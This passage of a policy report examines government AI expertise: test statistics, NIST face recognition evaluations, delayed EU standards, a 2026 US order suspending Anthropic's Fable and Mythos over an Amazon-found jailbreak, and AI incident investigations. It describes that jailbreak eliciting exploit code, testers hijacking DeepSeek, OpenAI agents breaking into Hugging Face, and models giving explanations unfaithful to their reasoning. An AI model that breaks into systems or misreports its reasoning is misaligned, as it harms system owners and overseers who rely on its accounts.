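or about 3.8 percentage points either way. The interval therefore runs from roughly 63% to 71%. Halving it would take 2,400 questions.

This calculation treats the 600 questions as a random sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar ones. The interval is too wide if an official cares only about those 600 questions, because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty. It may be far too narrow if the official cares about chemistry in general and the questions aren't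 typical of it.

The interval also leaves out mistakes that push every score in the same direction. If the answer key is wrong for 30 of the 600 questions, the score could be off by up to five points, and adding more questions of the same quality wouldn't help. Leaked questions would raise the score, and poor software around the model would lower it.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing their separate intervals ignores which questions each model got right. Suppose the first model gets 402 right and the second 382, so that their intervals overlap. If only the first was right on 40 questions and only the second on 20, the first model's lead is 3.3 points, give or take 2.5, so it is probably real. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many published rankings may contain differences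 that are just noise.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. NIST describes two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A benefits office would want to know this, because two people with identical claims should get the same answer.

### Check that scores predict performance

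A test may be precise and still measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test ranks models in the same order as a history test, it may be measuring general ability more than mathematics.

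The most useful check is whether models with higher scores do better at real work. The team can follow a few products after agencies start using them and compare each product's error rate with its test score. This is slow, and newer models may have replaced those products by the time the results arrive. But if the scores don't predict real errors, the team should change the test, even if sellers and buyers have got used to it.

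### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, and its tests are a good model for measuring AI. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers never see, then publishes the results with their names.

NIST (2018) tested 127 face recognition algorithms from 39 developers on 26.6 million photos. The task was to find another photo of the same person in a large database. Only 0.2% of searches failed, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The best products were still much more accurate than the rest, so a buyer who knew only that the technology was improving could easily have chosen a bad one.

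The tests measured this improvement, but it is much less clear that they caused it. Developers told NIST that the gains came from adopting deep neural networks, which were also transforming other kinds of image recognition. Public rankings probably gave developers a reason to adopt the networks sooner, though nobody knows how much difference this made.

In 2019 NIST tested whether the accuracy of face recognition software varied between groups of people. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. They counted false positives, where the software matches photos of two different people, separately from false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person.

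False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With high-quality photos from immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may matter, although the study did not test causes. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false positives.

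The photos also affected the results. In police mugshots, false negatives were higher for Asian and American Indian people. In border photos, which were of lower quality, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues therefore advise buyers to also test the software on their own images. NIST also tested prototypes, which may not have been the products on sale.

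### What buyers did with the results

Virginia made NIST's test a legal requirement for the facial recognition software its police use. It was the first US state to require a NIST evaluation, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology* section, in the version that applied until July 2026, required at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of photos and "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) lists the algorithms that police may use and tells them to confirm with the seller that they have the listed version.

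This gives a small police force the benefit of tests it could never afford. But the 98% rule is weaker than it looks. A true positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person, not how often it suggests the wrong one. The state also accepts results from one-to-one matching, which is used to check passport photos, although police usually search a whole database. Some of the other scores it accepts come from searches with no minimum similarity, which always return candidates even if the person isn't in the database. The law limits the damage by barring the state police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. An expert could have explained the rule's weaknesses to the legislature before it chose the 98% threshold.

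In Britain, the Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the face recognition software that police use to search about 19 million custody photos. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that when a person was in the database, the software found them in more than 99% of searches. But Quinn reports a false positive rate of 5.5% for black people and 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people.

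Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that in September 2024 the chiefs ordered a stricter threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The stricter threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

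The Home Office later bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. The test helped, but only after a delay that publishing the first results in 2024 might have shortened. Information about better products was already public. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using a version from 2020, although NIST had recorded improvements in later ones.

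### NIST's newer work and Inspect

In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE, which applies the design of the face recognition tests to other kinds of AI. Someone with a private dataset proposes a task and learns how well leading models perform it. Developers learn how their models compare with others on data the developers haven't seen. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST scheduled testing to begin in August.

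AITE gives a hospital or a fire service a reason to contribute data, which makes it easier to find tasks that resemble real work. But taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away. Face recognition companies had a strong reason to enter NIST's tests, because governments were important customers. AITE will be more useful if public buyers ask for its results.

NIST also helps other organisations design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for doing this.

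NIST's work on AI agents, which can act for a user by sending email or buying goods, is mostly about getting companies to agree on standards. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. If an agent places an order, for example, the shop needs to know whom the agent is acting for. The announcement also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which could make foreign buyers wonder whether a standard is good for them or only for American companies.

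In 2024, Britain's AISI released Inspect, free software for testing language models. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a way of scoring the answers. Other teams can rerun the test on a new model or look for mistakes in the scoring, though the results won't mean much if the tasks were badly chosen. A company would find it hard to make money from software like this and still have everyone use it, so it is reasonable for a government to pay for it.

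### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. European standards bodies write harmonised standards for meeting these duties at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The standards were due by August 2025 and slipped into 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, a shortage of resources, the need for a large and diverse committee to agree, and requests for standards in areas with no established practice. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) cited missing standards among its reasons for postponing the duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August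 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

People who apply for a job or a loan therefore go up to 16 months longer without the Act's protections. Companies that prepared early may have spent money sooner than they needed to, and those that waited gained time. The Commission estimates that its proposal could save €297 million to €433 million, but that range covers the whole package of changes, so it doesn't measure the cost of the late standards.

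Keeping the original dates would have been expensive too. When the EU introduced cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly outside assessments until a harmonised standard arrived in 2025. In an invented example, if 5,000 companies each spent an extra €20,000 to prove compliance without a standard, the total would be €100 million, enough to pay for a €5 million-a-year measurement team for 20 years.

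More government experts could have worked out how to measure things that nobody had measured before, but they couldn't have made a large committee agree. Smith notes that revising a European standard for cement, which is much better understood than AI, has taken more than a decade.

### What measurement has paid back

Some of NIST's measurement work has been cheap and very useful. NIST estimated that one project on calibrating electricity meters produced $3.3 million of benefits a year and cost $80,000, a ratio of 41 to 1.

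NIST also lists 16 economic studies of its programmes, published between 2000 and 2010, with an average benefit of $47 for every dollar spent. The median is $8.50, and without the five highest results the average would be about $7.50. Two of those five are studies of the same technology, a way of controlling who can use a computer system.

NIST chose programmes that seemed to have had an effect on industry, so the average probably overstates the return on its work as a whole. Most of the data come from interviews and surveys, in which companies have to guess what they would have done without NIST. Other errors understate the return. Link and Scott explain that the studies usually miss some benefits, often because they can't trace them all the way to the final customer. They also warn against directly comparing ratios between studies, because each study counts different things.

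These ratios don't show what an extra dollar would achieve, either. Doubling NIST's spending on electricity meters would probably not produce another $3.3 million of benefits. An AI test can also become too easy within a year, while a calibration method can last for decades.

The programme on the list most like AI testing gives search engine developers shared data to test their engines on. Its ratio was 5 to 1, which is a better starting point for a budget than 47 to 1, although one old study is weak evidence about AI.

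### Could industry write the standards?

Many good standards come from industry. No government told companies to develop USB, which lets devices from different makers connect. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within six months. MLPerf, a set of tests run by a group of companies and universities, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Speed is easy to define, and competitors check each other's entries.

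In these cases the members wanted the standard to work and could see when it didn't. A company can easily tell when a plug doesn't fit, but security flaws are harder to see. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, came from a standards committee with heavy industry involvement. Devices that used it worked well together, but in 2001 researchers showed how attackers could recover its keys.

Industry also has less reason to get a standard right if the people harmed by a bad one aren't customers. Police forces and software companies could agree on a face recognition standard that suited them both without consulting the people who might be wrongly identified.

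Governments also have interests that can affect the standards they set. NIST recommended a method for generating random numbers that many cryptographers suspected contained a backdoor for the National Security Agency, and withdrew it in 2014. A public body should therefore publish its reasoning and let outsiders look for flaws in its standards. For AI agents, it makes sense to let companies write the protocols and have government experts test how secure those protocols are.

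### Who would measure without government AI experts?

Companies and universities would keep producing plenty of tests, but buyers would have trouble knowing which to trust. Private certifiers could help, though the companies they judge would often pay them.

Ordinary measurement laboratories could do a lot of this work. The National Physical Laboratory, which is not an AI institute, tested the British police software, and the part of NIST that runs AITE is separate from CAISI. These laboratories know how to keep data secret and estimate errors, and they already have a reputation for independence. They would need to hire some people who understand language models, but a government could pay for that without funding a whole institute. The case for an AI institute is stronger for tests that need unreleased models or classified information.

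## Advising ministers, legislators and regulators

If a team finds that a model completes 73% of a set of hacking tasks, a minister still can't decide from that number alone whether to restrict the model. Somebody has to turn the finding into a choice between possible rules, then check that the wording of the chosen rule does what its drafters intend. Governments would need this help even if alignment proved easy, because they would still be writing rules on misuse, purchasing and concentration of power.

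### From a finding to a rule

Advisers start by turning a worry into a question that evidence could answer. For example, they might replace "Is this model dangerous?", which is too vague to test, with "Does it help criminals do anything they can't already do with other models?" This step has failed if the question assumes its own answer, as "How should we license frontier models?" assumes that they should be licensed.

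Next, advisers gather evidence. They can use the developer's own tests, which are quick to get, or run new ones, which are slower but easier to trust. If there is only time for the developer's tests, advisers should at least show them to someone who would gain from finding a fault. Evidence that comes only from companies the rule would help or hurt is a bad sign.

Advisers state how sure they are of a finding and what would change their minds. A minister given only a number can't see how uncertain it is, and one given ten pages of caveats can pick whichever caveat suits. The list of options should include doing nothing, and should give the consequences of each option if the finding turns out to be wrong. Officials sometimes skew the choice by placing the option they want between two absurd ones.

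Once ministers have chosen, lawyers draft the rule and advisers check the draft against a list of real systems to see which ones it covers. Then they set a date for reviewing the rule, or an event that triggers a review. Without either, an obsolete rule can stay in force for years because nobody is responsible for reviewing it.

### How a computing threshold goes wrong

Laws on frontier models have to define which models they cover. Many do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer.

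For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

The presumption applies to the older model but not to DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. An official who used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the presumption covered both models.

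The wording of a compute threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with another 2 × 10²⁴. If the law counts only the small model's own training, that model falls below the threshold, though it may have most of the large model's abilities.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If, for illustration, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. Meanwhile, developers with more chips would train many unremarkable models that exceed the threshold. The rule would then cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

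Compute is still a reasonable first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The AI Act also allows for corrections. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The procedure also includes technical advice, since a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model.

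### The Mythos and Fable decisions

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and let it restore them 18 days later. No law set out a procedure for either decision.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

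Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but by the time Fable came out the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls.

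On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. By the next morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and cyber director Sean Cairncross were meeting to discuss the jailbreak.

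Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it 90 minutes to do so. Just after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and it switched both models off for everyone that night.

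Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but talks stalled on 16 June. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

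The jailbreak was probably minor. It got Fable to find some software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic may well have been dismissive, but if its comparison is right, the order removed Fable for something that other models could still do.

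### Why CAISI's tests counted for little

CAISSI, then still called CAISI, had tested the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and AISI among those who tried to break the safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments that month.

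The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, issued the order. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. It also cites Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. The centre's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

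No official had a legal duty to consult the centre, and its director, Fall, had little standing. In April the White House had removed the previous choice, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Fall resigned in July after about two months in the job, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

CAISI's tests may also have addressed a different question from the government's. Safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a hole, and nobody had agreed in advance how serious a hole had to be before the government would act. A test of safeguards also couldn't show who was using Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access.

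Hiring better testers would have solved none of these problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model costs £10 million a day and that a reported jailbreak has a 10% chance of being serious. If it is serious, leaving the model up would cause £1 billion of harm. Experts can find out in two days whether the jailbreak is serious.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the model up | £100 million |
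| Suspend it for 18 days | £180 million |
| Suspend it for two days, test, and extend to 18 only if the jailbreak is serious | £36 million |

If officials would otherwise have chosen the 18-day suspension, experts who are always right save £144 million when officials always follow their advice. The saving falls to £48 million if officials follow it one time in three, and to zero if they never do.

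It would help if the law required anyone who restricts a model to obtain the centre's written assessment within 48 hours, and to explain to Congress any decision to overrule it. The assessment shouldn't be binding, because ministers may know things that testers don't, such as who is using the model.

Agreeing in advance which jailbreaks count as serious would also help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but the companies sell the models being assessed, so government experts should help decide which score justifies intervention.

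The government's own standard was much vaguer. An administration official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. Nobody has defined that level, so a company that knows its training compute still can't tell whether it needs permission. The official did not think other models reached that level, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched an earlier version of Mythos on a range of hacking tests.

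### Experts who work for the legislature

Experts who work for ministers may be little help to a legislature. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The government was reorganising AISI's parent department that summer, which may explain some of the delay, but a committee with its own experts would not have had to wait.

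The US Congress once had about 200 people advising it on technology at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided what the office would study. Staff worked with outside panels that included people who disagreed, and usually set out several policy options instead of recommending one. By the end, the office cost about $22 million a year and had produced around 750 studies.

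Some of the office's work changed the law. In 1983 it found little evidence that lie detectors work for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. In 1984 the office published a paper concluding that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on, which angered supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme.

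Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics called the office slow, since a study could take two years, and argued that other bodies could do the work. Closing it saved roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. Congress lost a staff who knew both the science and the committees, and a board that made it hard for either party to dismiss a report as the other party's work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

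| Body | Who steers it | What it usually produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | Members of Congress from both parties | Long studies with policy options | Too slow for some votes |
| Science team at the Government Accountability Office (since 2019) | The head of the office, often at the request of committees | Full assessments and two-page summaries | Belongs to an agency built mainly for audits |
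| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (since 1989) | MPs, peers and outside experts | Four-page briefings without recommendations | Does little original research |

The American audit office has more than 100 people on its science team and can demand records from federal agencies. The British office is far smaller. Its briefings draw on interviews and outside review, and are good preparation for a debate. Neither office routinely tests unreleased models, so both depend on what companies, academics and the ministers' own institutes tell them.

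A legislature needs a few people who can read a test report, notice what the testers left out and check a draft definition against real models, not a second AISI. They would also need a legal right to see AISI's unpublished results, with security clearance where necessary.

### Bills on CAISSI's legal status

No statute requires CAISSI to exist, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. The main attempt to change this is the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later but put off deciding how much money the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

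Members amended the bill to require an assessment of how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, according to the House Science Committee. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Testing would stay voluntary, and the centre would gain no power to regulate. As of August, the legislation tracker Modern Action listed no scheduled House vote.

The bill would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it would do much less to make anyone listen to its advice. It would probably have changed nothing in June 2026, because the officials who ignored CAISI could also have ignored a statutory centre.

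The bill's text could also use another check. According to the bill tracker PRIA, the section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment, while the bill authorises money through fiscal year 2032. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, nine months before the funding authorisation ends.

A broader draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would give the centre a role closer to a regulator's. The centre would license private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years. Transformer reports that this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

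Members of both parties kept pushing for action after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes an August effort to add AI containment rules to another bill and get it through committee in September. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The White House prefers to cooperate with industry, and on 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with these companies instead of regulating them.

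### The British debate

Britain's government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but AISI still has no regulatory powers. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (October 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

AISI has a conflict of interest as an adviser. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and a company may show it less if its advice leads to rules the company dislikes. A legal right of access would ease that pressure.

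Making AISI the regulator would create a different problem, because it would be judging whether its own rules work. It is probably better for AISI to test and advise while another body enforces the rules. That body would still need a few technical staff, or it would have to accept whatever AISI told it. According to Transformer, AISI already feeds its findings into regulatory regimes, so the arrangement could build on existing work.

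### Advice against a rule

Technical advice can also show that a rule isn't needed. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed whether to restrict open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time and recommended monitoring the risks instead. A ban would have been hard to reverse, since developers and researchers would have moved to foreign models. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Fable is a second example, because a quick test would have shown that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

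An institute may be slow to advise against restrictions, since more rules usually mean more work and a bigger budget for it. Legislators can check how often it has recommended against one, and if it never has, they should get a second opinion. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill might have the opposite bias and never recommend a restriction.

It is hard to show that advice improves rules on average. Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment credited it with savings many times its budget, but nobody knows what Congress would have done without it. Ministers can also cite experts to justify a decision they have already made. The best evidence comes from narrow cases, such as a definition that covers the wrong model, where anyone can check whether the advice was right.

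### Who would advise without in-house experts?

Companies would offer plenty of advice, much of it competent, but most of it would serve their own interests. In June 2026, the accusation against Fable came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the most detailed rebuttal came from Anthropic. Universities, think tanks and national academies are more independent. They can answer questions that aren't urgent well, such as whether a compute threshold still makes sense, but few of them can test a new model over a weekend.

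Ordinary agencies would provide some of the remaining advice. Parliamentary lawyers can write a definition but don't know whether DeepSeek-V3 meets it. Intelligence agencies can judge a hacking technique quickly, but they may want to keep it for their own use and rarely explain themselves to a legislature. In-house AI experts are therefore most valuable when a decision can't wait and everyone else who understands the question has a stake in the answer.

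## Investigating AI incidents

Good rules and careful buying reduce accidents but won't prevent all of them. If alignment is easy, investigators will rarely need to suspect that a model had aims of its own, but they will still have to find out which of several more ordinary causes led to the accident.

### Why obedient models still cause accidents

Sometimes the operator gives a bad instruction. If a council tells a model to clear the oldest repair requests first, a gas leak reported this morning will have to wait until a gate that broke last month is fixed. Robodebt was a much costlier case of software doing what officials specified. Bad data can do as much harm. A model that plans ambulance routes from an old map will send crews to a closed bridge.

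People also trust software too much. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

Attackers can hijack a model, as CAISI's testers did with DeepSeek's. Systems can also go wrong together even when each follows its owner's rule exactly, as two pricing programs did on Amazon in 2011. The programs belonged to two sellers of the same biology textbook. The first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. Starting from $100, the price would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the actual price peaked at roughly that level before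 someone noticed.

### The steps of an investigation

An investigation starts when someone notifies the investigators, so a government first has to choose which events must be reported. A rule that covers only deaths would leave out near misses, which are more common and just as informative, while one that covers every odd answer from an AI would produce more reports than investigators have time to read. A sensible rule would cover serious harm and any safeguard failure that could have led to it. If investigators keep learning about incidents from the news instead of from reports, the rule isn't working.

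Next, the company preserves the evidence: the logs, the exact version of the model, its instructions, its data and any software connected to it. Companies often delete logs within weeks to protect customers' privacy, so an investigator needs the power to stop deletion on the first day. This step fails if the supplier can produce only the current version of the model.

Investigators then reconstruct what the model received, what it did and what the people involved saw. They should interview staff early, before colleagues compare their accounts. They can also ask the model why it acted as it did, but its answer is only a lead, because models can give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision. A common mistake is to start the timeline when the harm occurred, which leaves out the decisions that made it possible.

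Technical skill matters most when investigators test rival causes. Suppose a hospital's AI system sorts doctors' letters and marks 60 of 1,000 urgent cases as routine. The supplier had recently updated the model, and the hospital had changed the software that scans the letters. Investigators run the same 1,000 cases through all four combinations of the old and new model with the old and new scanning software.

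| Model | Scanning software | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 |
| New | Old | 12 |
| Old | New | 14 |
| New | New | 60 |

The supplier could show that its update was nearly harmless with the old scanner, and the hospital could show the same for its new scanner with the old model. Together the changes added 50 mistakes, 44 of which neither change would have caused alone. If nurses had still been checking every case and catching four mistakes in five, the hospital would have missed 12 patients instead of 60, so the lack of checking was also a cause. An investigator would need the old model to fill in half the table.

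Recommendations should go to somebody who can carry them out, and should be specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, "repeat the trial after every update" is specific enough, but "improve oversight" is too vague. Finally, investigators go back to see whether the change was made and whether it worked, and they should not close a case just because a company has promised to act.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

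The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) explains that Congress separated the two in 1974 and also gave the board the job of evaluating government agencies that deal with transport safety. It would be awkward for the board to evaluate the regulator that certifies aircraft if both had the same boss.

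The National Transportation Safety Board's independence has limits. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. By law, the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and Brown sued.

The board gets much of its expertise from the companies it investigates. It makes the manufacturer, the airline and others "parties" to an investigation, and their engineers work alongside its own staff. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The companies' engineers know the machine, but they have reasons to steer attention away from their employer's product. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study for the board, raised this conflict of interest. The board's main protection is that it writes the conclusions itself.

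The board also separates cause from blame. It determines a "probable cause" and makes recommendations, but it can't regulate or punish anyone, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. An engineer who admits a mistake to the board still takes a risk, because the facts can come out in court, but the risk is smaller than in a criminal inquiry.

All this is fairly cheap. The board had 416 employees in September 2025. For 2027, the president requested $145 million for 445 staff, plus $42 million to move the board's headquarters. The board takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones a year. Excluding the move, that averages roughly $83,000 per case, although most cases are small and a major crash costs far more. At the same cost per employee, an AI team of 20 would cost about $6.5 million a year.

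### What transfers to AI

The separation from the regulator would transfer easily to AI. The same principle suggests that AISI and CAISI shouldn't lead investigations into models they tested before release, because they might have to report that their own test missed the fault. Their staff could still help, as the companies' engineers do. A legislature could also copy the rule about lawsuits.

Evidence is a bigger problem, because AI systems have no standard equivalent of the flight recorders that regulators require on airliners. AI failures can also be harder to notice than crashes, since a system can make thousands of slightly wrong decisions before anyone sees a pattern. But if the model has been preserved, investigators can come close to repeating the incident a thousand times to see what varies, which they can't do with an aircraft.

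The board already investigates crashes involving vehicles driven by AI. In the Uber case, it blamed the inattentive driver and criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers too little. A new body would be useful mainly for accidents that have no established investigator.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. American forces were using Maven, an AI targeting system made by Palantir.

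In March the Pentagon began investigating the strike on an Iranian school. By July it had released no results, and the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* in The Jerusalem Post, which cites CNN. In September Bloomberg reported the findings of officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes, although its headline names only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he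 believed a human made the final decision.

Most of these claims are compatible. A person can approve a strike while relying on a recommendation that nobody has had time to check. Investigators could find out how old the images were, whether Maven or a person first suggested the target, and how long the person who approved it spent looking. They could then show analysts the same outdated intelligence without a recommendation, and give Maven current images. If most analysts also chose the school, and Maven no longer did with current images, bad data would probably have been enough to cause the strike. If most analysts noticed the school, reliance on AI would look like a much more important cause.

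Outsiders can't run these tests because the department under investigation holds the evidence. Even the AI's developer may know little about an incident. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. An independent investigator would need security clearance and a legal right to see military records.

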